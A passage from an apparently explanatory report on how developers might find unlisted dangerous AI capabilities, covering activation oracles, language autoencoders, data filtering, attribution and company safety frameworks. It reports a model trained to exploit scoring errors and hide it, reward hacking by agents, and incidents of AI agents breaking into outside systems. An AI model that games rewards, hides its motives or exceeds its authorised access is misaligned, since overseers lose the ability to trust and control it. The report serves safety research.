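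An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square killings, and it revealed censored facts. But it sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations. The oracle was a copy of the model being studied, so it already knew the facts, and the extra training had loosened its restrictions.

That makes the oracle's answers unreliable as evidence about particular activations, but the oracle may still be useful for finding capabilities. If an oracle made from the chemistry company's model produced a working route, then wherever the answer came from, the company would learn that its model's weights contain most of what is needed. Used this way, the oracle would be another form of fine-tuning, and the company could get the same result more simply.

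*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach in part. Some oracles look useless because they answer "no" to almost every question, but the probability they give to "yes" still carries information. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but its probability of "yes" had an AUC of 0.83. The researchers also improved the training, mainly with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning. The new oracles are less vague but still often invent things.

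An easy safeguard is to ask the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the items on which at least eight of ten answers agreed, they had an answer for 19.4% of items, and 94.3% of those were right. The filter therefore discards about three in five of the right answers, so it works well for checking a suspicion but poorly for a search that must not miss anything. Answers can also agree and still be wrong. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that developed a blind spot for one concept. Their middle layers still contained the information, but the oracles gave the wrong word, usually with confidence.

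### Descriptions without a question

An oracle needs a question, and people who have never thought of an ability will not ask about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method uses two copies of a model. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from the text alone. Training makes the average of

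‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible, where R(z) is the reconstructor's copy. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which is limited to its dictionary of features, this method can use any sentence.

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which guessed what a model would be thinking about as it read a text. Without this initial training, some runs produced garbled text. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

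The descriptions have led to at least one discovery that nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated only the question into English.

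Researchers also tested a description by editing it. When the model was about to use "rabbit" as a rhyme, they changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model's rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

In a harder test, an AI agent had to work out the motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in how developers score answers, and to hide that it did so. When the agent could not see the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The text used to train the verbalizer did not mention the motive, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the model and so inherited its knowledge. Descriptions from a later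 layer were less informative, mentioning some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

Many of the details in a natural language autoencoder's output are invented. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 version was accurate on 64% of claims about the theme of a text, 28% of claims about a person or thing in it, and 24% of claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, trusting claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

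A description can be false even when the reconstruction made from it is good. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with two pairs of models, one trained on ordinary guesses and the other on deliberately false ones. Their reconstructions accounted for 70% and 68% of the variation, but 99.3% of the second pair's claims were wrong. Further training reduced the ordinary pair's accuracy from 21% to 7.6%. One likely explanation for the similar reconstructions is that both pairs correctly quoted the last word of the text, which gave the reconstructor most of the information it needed. The models were small and had little training data, so these figures may not apply to Anthropic's models.

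If the chemistry company applied this method while its model planned a hazardous route, the descriptions would probably mention synthesis and reaction conditions. That could alert someone who had never considered route planning. But the method would work only while the model was planning a route, and each activation takes hundreds of words to describe, so the company could examine only a small part of what its model does. The method also uses existing words, so it might have described AlphaZero's bishop move as "improving the position of a piece", and it might describe a new way of making a poison as "organic chemistry procedure".

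### Asking the model itself

The simplest method is to ask the model what it can do. Some evidence suggests that models can describe learned behaviors that their training data never described. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions whose answer was always the riskier option. The examples never mentioned risk-taking, but when the researchers asked the model to describe itself, it used words such as "bold". Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was less secure.

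Those are tendencies, and every training example displayed them. If a model could combine facts from scattered chemistry texts, its training data would contain no examples of it doing so. Self-description can also fail for tendencies. Some models in the same study had learned to behave differently when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. They could sometimes report that they had a trigger, but not normally what it was.

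In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour. They trained one model to predict facts about its own answers to questions, and trained a second model on the same information about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that the first had access to something beyond the training examples. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with more training, its predictions changed as well. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complicated ones.

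A developer could use similar training to have a model estimate its chance of solving a task, since running the model on the task shows how often it succeeds. But the model would learn to predict what it does by default, so an accurate estimate can still miss what it could do with a method the developer doesn't know about. If GPT-3 had predicted its own arithmetic scores perfectly in 2020, it would have predicted failure, because nobody was asking it to write out its steps.

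Small changes in wording also matter. The models that learned about invented people answered open questions well, but did hardly better than guessing when Karvonen and colleagues asked about the same facts in yes-or-no questions. A model can also list much less than it knows. Claude, for example, named fewer theorems than a far weaker model.

"What can you do that we have not tested?" is harder still, because nobody can train a model to answer it well without already having a list of the untested abilities. The model would probably draw on what people have written about AI, most of which concerns older models. The company could test each ability the model named, so false claims would do little harm beyond wasted work. But it would have no way to tell what the model had left out. The question is worth asking because it takes little effort, but a short or dull answer should not reassure the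 company.

### A reporter that learns what people would believe

Oracles and self-reports share a problem that the non-profit research group Alignment Research Center (ARC) described in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose an AI system predicts what security cameras will show after a series of actions in a vault that holds a diamond. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that it still seemed to be there. The system may represent the tampering internally, because doing so helps it predict the camera images. The problem is to train a "reporter" that uses the system's internal representations to answer questions, including whether the diamond is really there.

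The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward correct answers about situations that people understand. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One translates the system's knowledge into words, and the other works out what a person would conclude from the camera pictures and gives that answer. Because the person is right in every training example, the two reporters give the same answers and training rewards them equally. They differ only when the pictures mislead people, which is when the answer matters. ARC describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

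The chemistry company would ask the reporter whether a route works. Chemists can supply correct answers for routes they understand. But if the reporter predicts what a chemist would think, it will reject a route that works for a reason no chemist has noticed, and the company will get a confident but wrong answer about the ability it was looking for.

People have proposed many ways to favour the honest reporter, and ARC offered prizes for them. One idea was to reward answers that vary more with the system's internal state, since a reporter that imitates people might ignore most of that state. ARC replied in *ELK prize results* that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possibilities consistent with the pictures. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing any of the system's hidden knowledge.

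ARC's argument concerns the worst case, so it does not show that ordinary training will usually produce the wrong reporter. But activation oracles already behave similarly to the wrong reporter when they reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting good answers from models on tasks that people cannot supervise. No method reliably handled all three of the realistic difficulties they tried.

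The main training of natural language autoencoders doesn't use human answers, but a false description can reconstruct an activation nearly as well as a better one. The chess experiment used a stricter test of whether an idea helped someone else to play. A developer could copy this test by giving a model's explanation of some chemistry to a weaker model and checking whether the weaker model plans better routes to harmless compounds. An explanation that only repeated what chemists believe should add little. The developer would still need a way to tell which routes work.

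## Working from the training data instead of the model

The methods described so far all question a model or look inside it. A developer also has the training data, from which the model learned nearly everything it can do. Unlike the weights, this data is mostly text that people can read. A developer could therefore delete hazardous documents before training, identify which documents influenced an answer, or search the data for subjects that nobody thought to test.

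### Removing hazardous text before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public tests of filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from all the text, and others learned from text without documents related to biological weapons. The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself.

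Their filter has two stages. First, a program checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. A language model extracted these terms from 24,453 documents on the hazard. Any document containing at least two of them goes to a small language model, which judges whether the document is about the hazard. The first stage clears about nine documents in ten, so filtering adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and deleted every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

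Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. In that version the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

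The filtered models were also hard to retrain. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo safety measures added after training, but these models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the hazard. This suggests that they had never learned the material, whereas a password-locked model has learned the skill but doesn't show it without the password. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training text. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute the result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), arguing that the difference in retraining speed may come from the numerical form of the weights and not from missing information.

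Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in their prompts. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web or a database could retrieve the deleted text, so a chemistry model might still plan a synthesis route from reactions it had looked up.

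Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training a medium-sized model. Accuracy on questions about these hazards was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was only 8.7 percentage points without the filter.

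Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful text. They had no labelled real documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second step after a smaller classifier. The model trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazard questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter for a well-known hazard can therefore do well in testing and still fail on real data.

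A document can also be harmless overall but contain a few hazardous lines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. They therefore removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models.

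Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found that filtering worked better in larger models. Their models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a language model learns from text, and the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the largest model's performance for about $80 of computing.

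Other researchers have tried to make the removal last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pushed a model away from medical text during pre-training. To match an unfiltered model's knowledge of medicine, it then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a chosen set of weights, which the developer then deletes. This method tolerates some labelling mistakes, because hazardous documents the classifier missed may still affect mainly those weights.

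It is hard to know how much companies filter. OpenAI has said that it removed hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

One advantage of filtering for unknown capabilities is that it removes a subject rather than a particular ability. A company that deletes everything about nerve agents may also prevent abilities it never thought of, provided they depend on that text. Filtering can also produce a good control model for fine-tuning tests, because the filtered and unfiltered models differ only in whether their training data included a certain subject. But the developer has to train a second model and choose the subject.

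### Tracing an answer to its sources

After a tester has seen a chatbot produce a hazardous route, the training data could help show whether the model recited the route or put it together. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. The tool works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

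Reading through so much text for every answer would take too long. The researchers therefore sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, the program finds where it would fall in this order. The entries on either side show how much of the phrase appears anywhere in the data. The program repeats this from each position in the answer and keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long and contain rare words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how much vocabulary they share with the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer.

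In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found the same calculation, including its result of 210, in the training data. If OLMoTrace found a whole synthesis route in one patent, the model had probably memorised the route. If it found only scattered fragments, the model might have combined them or reworded a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of longer pieces of code once someone had renamed the variables. Chemical names could cause the same problem, since most compounds have several.

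Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Influence functions try to estimate the cause. Let f be some measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log probability of a particular answer. The most direct way to find out how much document i contributed to f would be to train the model again without it, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

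change in f without document i ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i,

where N is the number of documents. The vector g_i is the direction in which a change to the weights would most quickly worsen the model's predictions on document i, and q is the direction that would most quickly raise f. The matrix H measures how sharply the average error on all the training data rises as the weights move, so H⁻¹ gives less importance to directions in which the other documents hold the weights in place. A negative result means that the document made the answer more likely.

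H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations. Even with these, Liu and colleagues consider influence functions impractical for training sets of trillions of tokens.

Word matching and influence functions can also identify different documents. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the passages that most influenced a model's answer to a factual question did not always state the fact, though this mismatch decreased with scale.

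Both methods need an answer to start from, so the chemistry company could use them to find the texts behind a route only once it had the route. They would be most useful at that point, when the company could remove those texts before training its next model. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest using influence functions to find the documents that most improve a model's scores on tests of harmful abilities.

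*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* proposes a way to measure the influence of training data without first choosing a task, using copies of the model saved during pre-training. This measure might show that a document had an unusually large effect on the model, but someone would still have to work out what the model learned from it.

### Searching the data for subjects nobody listed

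A developer could also survey the data without starting from an answer. Software can turn each document into an embedding and group similar documents, as Automated Capability Discovery does with its tasks, and a language model can label the groups. But if the software sorted 3.2 billion documents into 10,000 groups, each would contain 320,000 on average, and a label like "organic chemistry" would not reveal that a group included three old patents.

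Sparse autoencoders can give finer descriptions, because one document can have many features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them to describe how two collections of text differ. Its examples compare models' answers, and in one of them Grok-4's answers anticipate users' needs more than another model's do. A developer could compare this year's training data with last year's in the same way, which would at least show which subjects are new.

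In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the records of those attempts are also training data. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to such records. The agents earned a small reward for every message they sent, and one feature showed that they had learned to send duplicate messages. While investigating this, the researchers noticed that the agents had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword count confirmed that both behaviors became more common late in training.

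Some developers now routinely use software to read these records. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a system that looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted, and says that no fixed set of rules could list all the forms this takes. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a similar system that looks for patterns in attempts with suspiciously high rewards. These systems look for unwanted behavior, but an attempt that succeeds in an unexpected way could also reveal a capability. Of the searches described here, this one seems the most likely to find an unknown capability, because the records show what the model did and not just what it read.

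Predicting what a model will learn from ordinary text is much harder. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers to questions about economics. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation, but training on them also shifted the model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) states that neither leading models nor human annotators can effectively identify the hidden signals in training data that cause some unintended behaviours.

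*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) proposes a way to measure how hard a dataset's effects are to foresee. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the whole dataset and predicts up to four behaviours that training will produce. A second copy compares each prediction with what the trained model does and scores it 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The dataset's surprisingness is 1 minus the best score, so it is 1 if every prediction is wrong.

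*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) works in the opposite direction, finding unintended behaviours in finished models and then tracing them to patterns in the data. All these studies concern tendencies and use fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than pre-training data. If a reader can miss the effects of a small dataset after seeing all of it, a summary of billions of documents is unlikely to reveal an unknown ability.

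### Abilities that no document contains

Even a perfect reader could miss something that no single document states. In the hidden cities experiment, GPT-3.5 had seen only distances and directions but named the right city 56% of the time. Another experiment from *Connecting the Dots* shows more clearly how little each document can contain.

The researchers fine-tuned models on short programs that flipped a named coin, each followed by the result. Some coins landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. A single flip is very weak evidence of which kind a coin is. If the two kinds are equally likely at first, seeing one head raises the chance of an 80% coin from 50% to only 53%. The researchers calculated that telling the two kinds apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

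After training, the researchers asked the models how likely each coin was to land heads. The models often got this wrong, but those trained on an 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on a 70% coin. Using only these probabilities, the researchers could identify which coin was used to train 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. A filter applied to the same training documents would have found only the results of coin flips.

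The researchers thought that 2024 models were unlikely to do this in ways that mattered for safety, because that would require much more complex inferences. They had also built datasets to teach particular hidden facts, whereas real training data is more varied and contains many irrelevant documents. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and current models are far stronger.

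Studies of grammar show the same kind of learning in models trained from scratch on ordinary text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction from the training data, and the models still generalised well to it. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect from removing direct examples.

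Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find out what such models learn from instead. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, including the one that makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "noticed herself" wrong. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and picked the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data. They then trained new models without those sentences. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of direct examples.

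Grammar is easier to infer than chemistry, because thousands of sentences can give evidence of one pattern. The protein models are a closer comparison. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Predictions improved with model size even when the training data contained no viral proteins, by 36% as much as when the models were trained on everything (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The filtered data still included non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. The model had learned part of the ability that the filter was meant to remove, and had learned it from harmless data.

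*Deep Ignorance* seems to show the opposite, since its filtered models did no better than guessing on the stricter test. But many questions on that test are about particular facts, such as the result of a certain experiment, which a model can't work out from other texts. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but less well for general tendencies. A synthesis route may fall between the two. Each reaction is a precise fact, but it also appears in texts about dyes and medicines, which a filter would keep. A model can also learn how to put reactions in order from texts about any kind of synthesis.

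Every filter described here also began with a description of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues took their word list from documents about the hazard, and Anthropic's researchers used written rules and labelled examples. A company that has never thought of a route could not supply the words, rules or examples to filter for it. It could not check every combination of documents, because a million chemistry texts form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three. It could ask a language model to look for dangerous combinations in the texts, but that would be asking it to plan hazardous routes, which is the test the company had not thought to run.

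## What developers and regulators do about capabilities on no list

The methods described so far help only if companies use them and act on the results. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, as they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These documents set out how the companies will assess and limit catastrophic risks.

### How a safety framework works

A framework names a few areas of capability, such as cyberattacks, and sets thresholds in each. A threshold describes something a model might be able to do. The company tests each new model and, if it decides the model has crossed a threshold, applies the safeguards for that threshold.

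OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the decision required stronger safeguards.

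An unlisted capability has no threshold, so no test result can trigger a safeguard. The developer can still act if someone notices the capability, but it has not committed to any particular response.

Even a listed area can have gaps. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can help novices create known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat. The trained chemist in the earlier example, who wants a new route to a known substance, fits neither description well. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was ordinary at biology but unusually good at planning chemical syntheses might therefore stay below both thresholds.

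### What happened to OpenAI's "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI originally planned to search for risks that were not on its list. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four categories of risk (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy), called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive", and made the search for other risks one of its five main elements. In a written statement for the US Senate, OpenAI's Aleksander Madry described these "unknown unknowns" as "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

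OpenAI's 2023 framework gave few details of how the search would work. OpenAI would keep assessing whether to add a category, follow new research and watch for misuse. It also held a public contest, described in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, that offered $25,000 in credits to up to ten of the best entries on preventing catastrophic misuse, partly to identify less obvious areas of concern. A contest like this can suggest new things to test, but the entrants have no special knowledge of what an unreleased model can do.

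The 2025 version no longer includes this search for unknown unknowns. None of the twelve entries in its change log mentions the removal, though one records that safety drills now have lower priority.

OpenAI now uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. The capability must be measurable, and there must be an identifiable, plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must involve death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

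These criteria keep the list short and testable, which is reasonable for a document that can stop a release. But a capability that nobody has described cannot meet the first two. The framework also lists "research categories" for capabilities that do not yet meet the criteria, such as autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats. These categories help when people can describe a capability but cannot yet measure it well.

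The 2025 framework deals better with unknown levels and unknown methods. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best available supporting software. They should also fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights, and they reassess their tests as elicitation techniques improve.

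In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It covers four categories of risk and defines systemic risk in terms of "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, wording that suits known hazards better than unknown ones.

OpenAI still bases its practice on the earlier framework, but in August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it. The revision followed Astra's test results and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both the results and the incident concerned hacking, which was already on the list.

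### How the frameworks score on unknown risks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated all twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first posted in December 2025, revised in 2026). They did the rating for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One part of the rating covers whether a company commits to looking for unknown risks, with 70% of that part's score for using its own staff and 30% for using outsiders.

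| Company | Overall score | Coverage of known risks | Search for unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 38% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 63% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 18% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 43% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 18% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 13% | 0% |
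| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on unknown risks. The other three earned points for brief remarks, in which Amazon and G42 indicated that testing might reveal new risks and NVIDIA that it might test for "emerging risks". On most criteria, a company could raise its score a great deal by copying the best of its competitors, but on unknown risks that would raise its score only to 10%.

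The rating covers only written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended testing in 2022, for example, but the raters gave credit only for what was in its framework. OpenAI's framework, which scored zero, commits the company to review its categories when it learns significant new information, but not to look for such information. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's score deserves some caution.

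Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. It does not cover how version 3, which appeared in February 2026 after the assessment period, handles unknown risks. Version 3 dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally, and Anthropic published its reasons.

Google DeepMind's score of zero is for version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. That framework was the only one to cover all four risk areas the raters suggested, but it had no process for finding others. The previous version listed what monitoring after release should draw on, including misuse attempts and continued testing. Version 3.0 replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". According to Stelling and colleagues, only Meta commits to scanning for new risks after release or adding them to its descriptions of how harm could occur.

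### What the law adds

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, using information about the model, similar models and past incidents. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties.

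A signatory that ran only a fixed set of tests would therefore fall short of the Code's requirements. But the Code lets companies decide much of how they conduct the search, and a brief search may be enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, lists only the same four risks.

California instead requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. A developer cannot be fined for breaking a commitment that its framework does not contain, so the law gives it little reason to promise an open-ended search and some reason to keep its promises vague.

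The American commitments of autumn 2026 are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These terms do not directly address unlisted capabilities, but the minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could.

### Open-ended testing by experts

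In open-ended red teaming, experts in many fields look for hazards without a fixed list of tests. The developer gives them a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. They try it on difficult problems from their own work and record anything that surprises them. Other experts check whether each result is real and could cause harm. The developer then turns the confirmed findings into repeatable tests for later models.

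In the chemistry example, an industrial chemist might ask for a cheaper way to make a painkiller and notice that the model combined reactions from papers nobody had connected before. The chemist could then ask whether the model would do the same for a poison.

The main weakness of expert testing is the small number of people. If an ability appears in one conversation in 10,000, twenty experts who each hold fifty conversations together have about a 10% chance of seeing it. They can improve their chances by asking harder questions than most users would, but mainly in their own fields. Automated task generation covers more subjects, but its graders are worse than experts at recognising correct but unusual answers.

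Companies may also fail to use what the experts find. None of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% on including red-teaming results in the company's account of how harm could occur. If a finding never leads to a new test or threshold, it may not affect how the company handles its next model.

### Giving outside evaluators deeper access

Outside evaluators can bring expertise that a company lacks, but they often get little access or time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

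| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers only | Minimal | Minor updates or models that pose low risk |
| AL2 | Some internal values, such as activations or token probabilities | Substantial | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

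The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels correspond to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On this reading, even the lowest level could count as appropriate.

An outsider's level of access determines which search methods they can use. With AL1, an evaluator can write new prompts or have a model generate them. Forecasting rare answers from token probabilities requires AL2, while fine-tuning and searching for steering vectors require AL3. Evaluators also benefit from knowing what the company has already tested, because they can then spend their time on something else.

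Open-ended work also takes time. Outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be long enough to run tests prepared in advance, but it leaves little time to investigate anything unexpected. The longest reviews Charnock and colleagues consider last more than 20 working days.

Deeper access has risks for the company. An evaluator could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design, or plan a cyberattack with a version of the model that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements and with software that lets evaluators study a model's internal workings without receiving its weights. But this software might block tests its designers did not anticipate, which is a bigger problem in an open-ended search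 than in a standard evaluation.

### Widening access in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first, watches what happens, and then lets more people use it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists this as a possible safeguard. If a dangerous ability appears at an early stage, the company can restrict the model before most people can use it.

Suppose 1,000 early users make a million requests and nobody finds a dangerous ability. By the rule of three, any such ability probably appears in fewer than three in a million similar requests, provided that somebody would have recognised it. This limit is less reliable for later users, because companies tend to give early access to people they trust.

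Staged release also depends on the company being able to withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, people can keep copies and use them without monitoring.

### Searching the records

Companies can look for unexpected uses of a model in records of its conversations. To protect users' privacy, Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, for example, lets analysts do this without reading individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups the summaries by their embeddings, and analysts study the labelled groups.

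A system that groups users by what they use a model for could reveal an ability that many people have found. If more chemists began using the model for synthesis planning, the company might notice that group growing and investigate. But to protect privacy, the system leaves out groups with too few people. A single user who had discovered a hazardous route would probably be missing from the results or included in a large, general group.

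In 2026, Anthropic searched for a specific kind of incident in a much larger set of records, which came from its own testing and training, not from customers. In July the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

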